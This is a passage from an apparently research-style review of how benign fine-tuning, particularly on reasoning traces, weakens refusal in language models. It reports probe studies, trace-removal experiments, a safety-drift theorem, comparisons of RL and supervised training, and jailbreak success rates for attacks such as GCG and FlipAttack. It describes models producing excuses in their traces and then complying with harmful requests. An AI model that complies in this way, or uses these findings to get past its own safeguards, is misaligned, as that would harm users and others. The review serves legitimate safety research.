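In the two models that did become less safe, nearly all the harmful answers came with a reasoning trace. The smaller model gave harmful answers in 41.7% of responses with a trace and 1.9% of those without. For the larger model, the figures were 39.2% and 4.2%. Each model used the same weights for both kinds of response, so damage to shared components isn't enough to explain the harm unless it matters mainly once the model starts reasoning. However, whether to write a trace was left to the model. A model that was already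 going to refuse may have begun with an apology instead of a trace, in which case the missing trace would be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

### Harm that stays readable

If fine-tuning damaged the components that recognise harm, the model's activations should separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly afterwards. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). The training data were harmless and came from five datasets, covering general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), programming instructions (Code-Alpaca), school maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). None of the datasets had long reasoning traces.

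The researchers trained probes for harmfulness on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template. The template is the fixed text that follows the request and hands the turn to the model, so its last token comes just before the model starts writing. At each position they computed

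d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

They then divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original. Suppose the averages start at 4 and −4 with a spread of 1, so d′ is 8. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average from 4 to 0 and widens the spread to 1.3, d′ falls to 4 / 1.3 = 3.1, and the model has kept 0.38 of the original separation.

At the end of the request, the fine-tuned models kept 0.97 to 1.13 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of 0.38, compared with 0.87 for the rest. The harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer moved furthest. Fine-tuning seems to leave recognition of harm largely intact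 but change what happens between that recognition and the start of the response.

The separation at the request was less complete on requests from other datasets, where the less safe models kept a median of 0.84. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the end of the template causes the loss of refusal.

Given these results, any shared components that training damages are more likely to help turn recognition of harm into refusal than to help recognise harm. The results also cast doubt on reasoning training as the main cause, since training on GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B, while training on general instructions weakened it in nearly all of them. But the GSM8K runs used only 1,600 short examples, much less than Yan and colleagues' training.

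Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. They tested whether the damage comes from the examples whose updates conflict most with safety. Training on just 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7%, and low-conflict examples did about as much damage as high-conflict or randomly selected ones. This is evidence against the idea that a few unusual examples cause the damage. It is not evidence against the shared-components view, because even low-conflict examples may change the same weights.

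Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers. They copied activations between models from before and after fine-tuning and found that the final layer most affected whether the model favoured refusal or compliance. This result is almost inevitable, because the final layer's activation determines the next token. Cao and colleagues found that the models that lost refusals began to differ from the others much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

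Cao and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At the end of the request, the separation again remained in all 15 fine-tuned versions, at 1.01 to 1.04 times the original. At the end of the template, where this model starts its trace, the separation varied with the training data. It was 0.60 to 0.70 times the original after the three instruction sets, 0.80 to 0.89 after GSM8K and 0.97 to 1.03 after MedQA.

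These figures are hard to connect to refusals because the model almost stopped reasoning after training on the instruction sets, so the judges had to compare direct answers with answers that followed a reasoning trace. The original model also complied with 44% of the harmful requests before any of this training. In addition, the experiment fine-tuned a reasoning model on ordinary data, whereas the losses in s1.1 came from fine-tuning a chat model on reasoning data. Zhu and colleagues' models are closer to s1.1, and in them too, probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about 98% of the time after reasoning training. But the probes were retrained on each fine-tuned model, so the information survived, though not necessarily in its original form.

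## Does the middle of the reasoning change the outcome?

The accounts differ most on how much the trace affects the answer. The trace should make little difference if a model is ready to comply before it starts to reason, but it should matter a great deal if excuses or drift lead the model to comply. Researchers can test this by removing the trace, closing it early and making the model answer, or having the model rewrite everything after a given sentence.

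| Account | Trace removed | Trace closed early | Rest of trace rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses | More refusals | More refusals if the cut comes before the excuse | Outcome changes at the excuse |
| Step-level drift | More refusals | The earlier the cut, the more refusals | Compliance rises a little with each step |
| Settled before reasoning | Same outcome | Same outcome | Same outcome from every sentence |
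| Suppressed at the end | More refusals | More refusals | Little change, because the loss comes afterwards |

The shared-components account makes no firm prediction, because damaged weights could affect an answer whether or not the model writes a reasoning trace. Removing the trace is the easiest test, but three of the four accounts in the table predict the same result. Rewriting the trace starting from each successive sentence distinguishes the accounts better, but few researchers have done it.

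### Switching reasoning off

Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave unsafe answers slightly more often with reasoning turned on. Yan and colleagues ran the same comparison on HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in each study.

| Model | AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, off | On | HEx-PHI, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | – | – |
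| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 7.6% | 23.1% |

Reasoning raised the rate in all eight comparisons. For the two models that appear in both studies, the increase on HEx-PHI was at least three times as large. The studies used different requests, and Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku as the judge, while Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Latif and colleagues also compressed the weights, which may have affected the two modes differently.

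The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, compliance was also higher with reasoning turned on for all four model sizes that Latif and colleagues tested, and three of the four got a worse safety grade from Llama Guard. Unfinished responses don't explain the increase. On prompts that got an answer both with and without reasoning, the rate still rose by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest.

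*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* made a similar comparison with four models and a harder set of prompts. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by what most of the responses did. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label in both modes, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning moved towards compliance on both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b moved towards refusal on both.

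The exception makes sense because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to go through safety policies in its trace. With reasoning switched off, the model skips the step where it learned to apply them. How a trace affects refusal therefore seems to depend on what the model learned to do in it during training.

The 70–97% agreement is weaker evidence that the prompt settles the outcome than it looks, because a majority label can hide large changes. The label stays the same if refusals rise from 20 to 31 out of 32, but changes if they rise from 15 to 17. Agreement can also be high by chance. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts with reasoning on, and two unrelated sets of labels with about that compliance rate would match on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of prompts.

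### Empty, short and lengthened traces

The R1-Distill models show a far larger effect. In *SafeChain*, which introduced the dataset of the same name, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied how long six of these models reasoned. In the first condition, they supplied an empty trace. In the second, they supplied a single sentence in which the model notes the request and decides that it can answer without much thought. In the third, they replaced the trace's end marker with a word such as "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to 310 requests from StrongReject.

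| R1-Distill model | Normal trace | Empty trace | One sentence | Lengthened trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 80.8% | 4.8% | 28.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama-8B | 53.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 57.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 49.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama-70B | 44.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.1% |

When they don't reason, all but the smallest of these models can refuse almost every plain request, and the smallest can refuse most. That is surprising for the five that began as pretrained models. They must have learned most of this behavior from R1's outputs, so they had refusals to lose, at least in responses without a reasoning trace. The results also rule out the strictest version of the view that the prompt alone determines the outcome, because the prompts and weights were the same in every column.

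Part of the improvement may come from the judging. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard and appear to have scored the trace and answer together, so an empty trace leaves less text to flag. When they scored the two parts separately across the R1 family, 36.5% of StrongReject answers were unsafe, and another 22.4% of responses had an unsafe trace before a safe answer. Removing the trace would eliminate that second group even if no answer changed. But the unsafe rates with an empty trace are so low that most of the unsafe answers must have disappeared too.

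Switching off reasoning could also make a model more likely to refuse because the empty trace itself acts as a signal to refuse. Yan and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that focus on the empty space between the reasoning markers when the model starts its reply. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. The distilled models may also have learned to link an empty trace with refusal if R1 often refused with little or no reasoning, but neither study tested this.

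The result of the one-sentence condition is harder to explain as a response to empty reasoning. The supplied sentence begins with "Okay", as these models' traces usually do, and even encourages a quick answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model still gave unsafe responses only 1.9% of the time. An affirmative first token is therefore not enough to produce compliance, and something the model normally writes after it must contribute. However, the sentence also refers to "the user", and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that openings that describe someone else asking tended to lead to refusal.

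Longer reasoning made all six models safer than their normal traces did, and the larger ones improved most. This counts against a simple version of drift in which every extra step adds risk. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace lets the model reflect on what it has written. Ri and colleagues also forced their models to reason beyond their natural stopping point but found no such benefit. The two groups used different models, and most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts were adversarial.

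The large gap between the distilled models and Qwen3 probably reflects differences in their training as well as in the tests. Alibaba trained Qwen3 for both modes, so it may refuse similarly in each. None of these comparisons includes the s1.1 models.

### Two probes with opposite readings

Two probe studies disagree about when refusal is lost in the same models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal score drops at the first token of the trace, while Yin and colleagues found that it stays high until the last few tokens. The disagreement covers the whole trace, because when Yang and colleagues prevented the initial drop in the Llama model, the score stayed higher throughout the reasoning that followed. If both scores measured the same thing, at most one of these results could be right.

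| | Score that drops at the start | Score that drops at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to build it | A chat model from the same family | The reasoning model itself |
| Contrast | Refusal-related attention heads on or off | Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones |
| Tokens used to build it | Averaged over the request | The last token of the trace |
| Layers | Average of all layers | Last layer |

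The first drop comes where the prompt ends and the trace begins, and the second where the trace ends and the answer begins. The earlier objections to the probes suggest that the first score may partly track readiness to apologise, and that the second may follow the harmful subject until the trace ends. On this reading, neither drop marks the point that determines whether the model complies.

Yan and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They built two probes for Qwen3-4B, one to distinguish harmful from harmless inputs and the other to distinguish refusals from compliant answers to harmful requests. Harmful and harmless inputs were easy to tell apart with reasoning on or off. Refusals and compliant answers separated late in the prompt with reasoning off, but overlapped inside the trace with it on. The score of a probe that mixed harmfulness with refusal could therefore stay high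 in mid-trace because the probe detects harm, while carrying little information about whether the model will refuse.

Ri and colleagues found a similar result, with weak separation in the middle of the trace. In both cases, the model may be undecided at that point, or the information may be present in a form that no single direction captures. Comparing a probe's predictions with what the model does when it continues from the same point would help to distinguish these explanations.

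Readings from single tokens are noisy too. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) used probes to predict harmful responses in seven reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When the probe read one token at a time, its estimated probability of harm changed by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%. Taking the maximum of each feature over all the tokens so far raised this to 92.5%.

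Both studies of the refusal drop averaged over many prompts, which reduces random noise but doesn't remove an effect that the same words or markers cause in every response. Pooling over tokens with a running maximum keeps the strongest activation from earlier in the text, so it is poorly suited to finding where a signal disappears. A single token can still be informative if researchers train the probe for that position, as the strong first-token results from Ri and colleagues show. To compare the start, middle and end of a trace fairly, researchers would need a separate probe for each.

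### An early decision within the trace

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "early". Ri and colleagues found that answers hardly varied once the first 20% of the trace was in place, but the traces in *HarmThoughts* average 56 sentences, and 20% of that is about 11 sentences. In s1.1-7B's trace on the white supremacist website, the legal warning is the sixth sentence and the first excuse is the seventh. Both could easily fall within the first 20% of a longer trace.

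Yong and Bach's 500-token limit would also cover only the first fifth of a 2,500-token trace, while Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens. A change that appears halfway through one group's traces could therefore count as an early decision in the other's. This difference doesn't resolve every conflict. The website trace has 26 sentences, and its first fifth ends just before the legal warning. If the outcome was already fixed by then, none of the excuses caused it.

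One explanation fits much of the evidence and partly reconciles the findings. The prompt and weights make some openings more likely, and the first few sentences often settle whether the model refuses or answers. The rest of the trace then works out that refusal or answer, with excuses where needed. This would explain why an empty trace changes so much in the distilled models while later sentences seem to change little. Real drift could still occur, as long as most of it happens early.

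The reconciliation fits R1-Distill-Llama-8B better than gpt-oss-20b, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B's outcomes often settled after the first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b's settled gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. They can't separate the effect of distillation from other differences between the models, since gpt-oss-20b is larger and OpenAI trained it differently.

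The results from lengthened traces are harder to reconcile with the idea that the outcome is settled. In R1-Distill-Llama-70B, extra reasoning after the model's normal stopping point cut unsafe responses from 44.7% to 13.1%. A "settled" outcome is therefore one that tends to stay the same when the model continues as usual, but it can evidently still change when someone makes the model reconsider.

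It is also unclear how far the results from Ri and colleagues apply to s1.1. Their four models usually refuse plain requests, while s1.1-7B answers most of them. The four models complied 26.5–86.9% of the time on the harder prompts that Ri and colleagues chose.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A decisive test would apply the probes and the rewriting method to the same traces, before and after a single fine-tuning run. s1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the obvious pair, but the Qwen model doesn't normally write a trace. A cleaner choice would be to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, which already reasons and refuses, on the 1,000 s1.1 examples. That training might not weaken its refusals, although the model's losses after training on SafeChain suggest that it could. The experiment would have four parts:

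1. Give both versions the same plain harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, and sample several traces for each.
2. At the end of the prompt and after every sentence, have the model rewrite the rest of the trace and answer many times. From the same points, also close the trace and sample answers immediately.
3. Read both existing refusal scores at each point, together with new probes trained for that position on harmful requests only.
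4. Give each version the other's complete traces and have it write only the answer.

The last part would separate a change in the traces from a change in how the model answers after a given trace. With invented numbers, the compliance rates might look like this:

| | Original model answers | Fine-tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's traces | 5% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned model's traces | 50% | 60% |

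Here most of the loss of refusals comes from the reasoning traces, since the original model also complies after reading the fine-tuned model's reasoning. If the 8% and 50% were swapped, the fine-tuned model would comply even after reading the original's cautious traces, and fine-tuning would mainly have changed how it answers.

The rewriting results would then show when the loss happens. If the prompt determines the outcome, each request's compliance rate should be near 0% or 100% before the first sentence of reasoning and stay there. If an excuse is effective, the rate should jump at the sentence where it appears, but not when the model writes a different sentence there. If there is drift, the rate should rise gradually within individual traces.

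The compliance rate could also be high from every sentence if the model's refusal is suppressed each time it closes the trace. Testing this explanation still requires switching off the suspected attention heads only at the closing tokens. If the new probes predict refusal up to those tokens, and the model then refuses with the heads off, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

The number of samples matters as much as the design. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 10 continuations per point, which gives a measured rate of 50% a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Using 50 continuations would reduce the error to about 7 points, but testing 50 requests with four traces each and 30 sentences per trace would then require 300,000 continuations for each version of the model. Testing every fifth sentence first, and filling in the others only where the rate changes, would reduce this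 number considerably.

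## Is reasoning training the cause, or missing safety training?

Many models refuse less after fine-tuning on reasoning data. Learning to reason could weaken refusal, but so could almost any further training, whatever the subject. Another possibility is that the data lacked examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal, so the model never learned to refuse after writing a reasoning trace.

If learning to reason weakens refusals, models that improve more at reasoning should lose more of their refusals, whichever training method produced the improvement. If any further training weakens refusals, the same amount of unrelated training should weaken them about as much. If the cause is a lack of safety examples, a model trained on safety examples alongside its reasoning data should keep its refusals.

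Earlier results count against the simplest version of each explanation. Qi and colleagues found that training on dialogue summaries weakened Llama-2's refusals far more than training on school mathematics did. Yan and colleagues' copying task left the average rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, so not all fine-tuning is equally damaging. Attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded much more often after the model was trained on SafeChain, even though that dataset contains safety examples. None of these cases involves harmful data. Yong and Bach contrast them with emergent misalignment, where training on harmful material such as insecure code makes a model misbehave in many other ways.

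### Twelve versions of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute released a version of Olmo 3 from each stage of training, so researchers can see where safety changes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7-billion-parameter versions. These include an Instruct branch for chat, a Think branch for reasoning, and five RL-Zero versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, each with a different objective. The table shows the share of each version's final answers that Claude Haiku judged unsafe.

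| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, then preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, then reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, then preference training | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
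| RL-Zero, mixed objectives | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

The finished Think and Instruct models are both far safer than the pretrained model, so a model can learn to reason and to refuse in the same training programme. Think still gave more unsafe answers than Instruct, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The AILuminate gap is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The SORRY-Bench gap is less certain, because its p-value of 0.009 is just above the 0.0083 threshold that Latif and colleagues calculate to allow for making six comparisons.

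Safety rose and fell between stages. Preference training made both branches less safe, so the Think branch's loss at that stage may have nothing to do with reasoning, since the chat branch got worse too. Reinforcement learning then lowered the unsafe rate in three of the four cases. Some of the changes are too small to interpret. When the researchers ran one Instruct version twice with the same settings, its rates differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate, so the rise from 8.9% to 9.8% may be noise.

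The gap between the finished branches could also come from their different data. According to *Olmo 3*, the Instruct data included examples of calling external functions, and its preference data encouraged concise replies, which have less room for harmful detail. Latif and colleagues widened this difference in length by letting the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 1,024. The two datasets may also have differed in how many refusals they contained. A fair comparison would use the same requests and refusals in both branches and vary only whether the responses include a trace.

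The RL-Zero models can't show a loss of refusals either, because the pretrained model rarely refused to begin with. They do show that the training objective matters: from the same starting weights, the rate at which they fulfilled harmful requests on SORRY-Bench varied by 45 points. Training on mathematics lowered the rate slightly on one test and raised it slightly on the other. Only the general version was clearly less safe than the pretrained model on both tests. By SORRY-Bench's own judge, it fulfilled 89.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 55.4% for the pretrained model. The low rate after training on instruction following could mean that the model refused more often or that its replies were less useful.

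### A theorem about safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards should leave refusals intact. They treat a model's response to a prompt as a choice among a finite number of paths. The starting model takes path r with probability p(r). A response that follows this path earns the reward with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). Training maximises

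average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The best solution gives each path the new probability

p*(r) = p(r) × w(r) / (average of w), where w(r) = exp(g(r) / β)

Training therefore makes successful paths more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The average safety after training is the average of s × w divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the starting model's paths. Subtracting the original safety gives

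change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

The covariance is the average of s × w minus the product of the averages of s and w. It is zero when safety is unrelated to success. Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof gives this exact equality.

Suppose half of a model's paths solve the task and have a weight of 3, while the other half fail and have a weight of 1. The average weight is then 2.

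| | Safety of successful paths | Safety of failed paths | Average before | Covariance | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unrelated to success | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Successful paths less safe | 80% | 100% | 90% | −0.1 | 85% |

In the second row, the average of s × w is (0.8 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1.7, so the covariance is 1.7 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.1. Dividing by 2 gives a change of −0.05, or a loss of 5 percentage points.

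The theorem assumes that training reaches the best solution exactly. It also assumes that training can change how often the model takes each path, but not that path's chance of being safe. To conclude that safety doesn't change at all, Cho and colleagues also assume that safety and success are independent. They argue that this holds when the reward is zero outside the target task, because every path on a harmful request would then get zero reward and have the same weight.

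This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics can therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests, which is the effect to be explained. If prompts were independent, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics couldn't affect refusals either. The theorem describes how a reward affects the prompts it applies to, but it doesn't rule out side effects on others.

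Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit for when safety and success are related. The change can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, which is the average of (p*/p − 1)² over the starting model's paths. In the example, p*/p is 1.5 for successful paths and 0.5 for the others, so the limit is √0.25 = 0.5, or 50 points, which is ten times the actual change. Their experiments used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, which is so small that the best solution would give the failed paths almost no probability. With such a small β, the limit in the example would be 1, so it wouldn't rule out a change of any size.

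### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Cho and colleagues tested six models trained by reinforcement learning and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, and compared each with its starting model. They gave the models 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets and used a HarmBench classifier to identify harmful answers. The table pools the results for all the requests.

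| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Reinforcement, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | Reinforcement, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | Reinforcement, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
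| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Across the six models, reinforcement learning with the GRPO and REINFORCE++ algorithms lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards maintains safety.

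However, the average fall comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model that already answered most of the harmful requests. All three models that started from chat models became slightly less safe. On the largest of the five datasets, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. This loss of safety is still much smaller than in the two supervised models with the same starting point.

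Those three models don't make a fair comparison, though, because reinforcement learning barely improved the 32-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues stopped the training early, and the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while OpenThinker reached 93.2% and s1.1 reached 91.6%. The model may have kept its refusals simply because it changed so little.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting even when it taught the model more. They trained four chat models on one task at a time and measured how far the models' scores fell on other tests. One task was Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

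| Model and training | Gain on Countdown | Average fall on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The gains and falls are in percentage points, and a negative fall is a small improvement. Two of the five other tests measured safety, but the main results give only the average of all five. That average would hide a 5-point loss on both safety tests if the other three scores each rose by 4 points. The study is therefore good evidence about forgetting in general but weaker evidence about refusals.

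Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. In their supervised runs, the models learned to imitate responses from a larger Llama model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own current responses, so training mostly shifts probability between responses it was already fairly likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own responses also caused much less forgetting when the researchers collected new ones at the start of each pass through the data, but not when they collected them only once, before training.

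Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference, which counts against Cho and colleagues' explanation that the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (2025) instead links forgetting to how far the model has moved, with or without a penalty. In its experiments, KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting equally well for both training methods. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. In a simplified simulation, they also found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

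Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, come closest to a matched comparison using full reasoning traces. They trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either by supervised fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3-32B or by reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on MATH500, at 85.0% and 87.8%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the supervised version fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement learning version stayed at 70.0%. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to damage other behaviour, but Huan and colleagues did not test refusals.

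### Why some models trained by reinforcement learning still comply

Yong and Bach seem to have found the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found. UniReason and Nemotron, which they list as trained only by reinforcement learning, complied with most StrongReject requests, and their output included excuses for complying.

The starting models explain most of this conflict. UniReason, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning model, began as a pretrained model, so it had no safety training to lose. Nemotron began as one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which already gave many unsafe answers. Neither case shows reinforcement learning removing refusals from a model that had them. In the three cases where Cho and colleagues started from a chat model, harmful answers rose by no more than about 4 points.

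The reward may also affect how often a model refuses. Rewarding correct mathematics doesn't directly favour either refusing or answering a harmful request, but rewarding helpful replies to open-ended requests could favour answering, especially if some of the requests are harmful. If the general version of RL-Zero was trained with this kind of reward, that might explain why it was the least safe. The RL-Zero versions also had different training data, though, so the reward is only one possible reason for the differences in their safety.

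The length of training is the hardest factor to judge. Nvidia describes its training of Nemotron as "prolonged", whereas Cho and colleagues stopped early. Testing refusals at regular intervals during a long run that starts from a chat model would show whether the 4-point rise in Cho and colleagues' largest model would level off or keep growing with more training.

### From five points to more than seventy

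The sizes of the losses also help to separate the explanations. All the increases below followed supervised fine-tuning on harmless reasoning data.

| Training data | Starting model | Harmful requests | Increase in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, short solutions | Eight models | HEx-PHI | 5.0 on average |
| 10,000 reasoning traces | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B-Instruct | HEx-PHI | 10.3 and 12.0 |
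| OpenThinker, about 114,000 examples | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Cho and colleagues' five datasets | 15.2 |
| s1.1, 1,000 traces | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Cho and colleagues' five datasets | 34.3 |
| s1.1, 1,000 traces | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | More than 75 |

Part of this range comes from differences between the tests. For the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the increase was 34 points in Cho and colleagues' test but at least 55 in Yong and Bach's. Cho and colleagues also began each reply with a phrase inviting the model to think step by step, which may have made the chat model less likely to refuse and so reduced the measured increase.

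An increase of five points is small enough that ordinary fine-tuning could explain it, but the increase in the s1.1 models is much harder to explain that way. Yan and colleagues also trained their models differently, using LoRA and short solutions rather than long traces.

In Cho and colleagues' test, the two supervised models, OpenThinker and s1.1, started from the same chat model and ended up with similar mathematics scores. OpenThinker trained on over 100 times as many examples, yet its rate of harmful answers rose less than half as much as s1.1's. Neither reasoning ability nor the amount of data can explain that difference, so something in the content of the data or the training settings must have mattered.

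Missing safety examples are a plausible part of the explanation, since adding 50 of them to the s1.1 data restored most refusals without reducing reasoning ability. This shows that a model can learn to reason and still keep most of its refusals. It doesn't prove that the missing examples caused the loss, because safety examples could also repair damage done by the reasoning traces.

The results fit a combination of causes better than any one of the three explanations. Supervised training on another model's long traces moves a chat model away from its earlier behaviour, and if the data has no safety examples, the model isn't trained to refuse in the new format. Training the same chat model on equally long traces that involve no problem-solving would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from the reasoning itself.

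## How reasoning changes resistance to adversarial prompts

A model can fail a safety test by complying with a plain harmful request, or by complying only when the request is disguised. The s1.1 models fail on plain requests after training on harmless data. Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) showed in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek* that deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data removes most refusals in a distilled reasoning model. Resistance to disguised requests, known as adversarial prompts, needs separate tests because it can change while plain refusals stay the same.

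### Plain and adversarial rates compared

Yang and colleagues gave both kinds of prompt to three reasoning models with no added protection. The table shows the attack success rates. GCG prompts contain text that a program has optimised to weaken refusals.

| Model | StrongReject (plain) | AdvBench (plain) | WildJailbreak (adversarial) | GCG (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 62.0% |
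| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 1.2% | 39.8% | 43.5% |

Qwen3-8B looks more than six times as safe as R1-Distill-Llama-8B on StrongReject, but the two are only 11 percentage points apart on WildJailbreak. The benchmarks contain different requests, so the difference between a model's scores on them doesn't measure the effect of disguising a request alone. When Zhu and colleagues took both plain and adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered about as many of each.

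The two failures can also change separately. Training Qwen3-8B on the SafeChain traces made it far more likely to answer StrongReject requests, but its rate on WildJailbreak only rose from 39.8% to 40.1%.

A model may refuse every plain harmful request and still be vulnerable to disguised ones, because its estimate of harm is only slightly above its threshold for refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain request scores 8 and that reasoning training raises the threshold from 3 to 6. The model refuses the plain request both before and after training, so a test using only plain requests would show no change. If a disguise lowers the score to 5, the model refuses the request before training but not after.

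### Switching reasoning on under attack

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, found this pattern when they varied how much models reasoned. They tested 520 AdvBench requests, first as written and then under three published attacks. The table shows the share of requests refused with reasoning off and with reasoning limited to 4,096 tokens.

| Prompts | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
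|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
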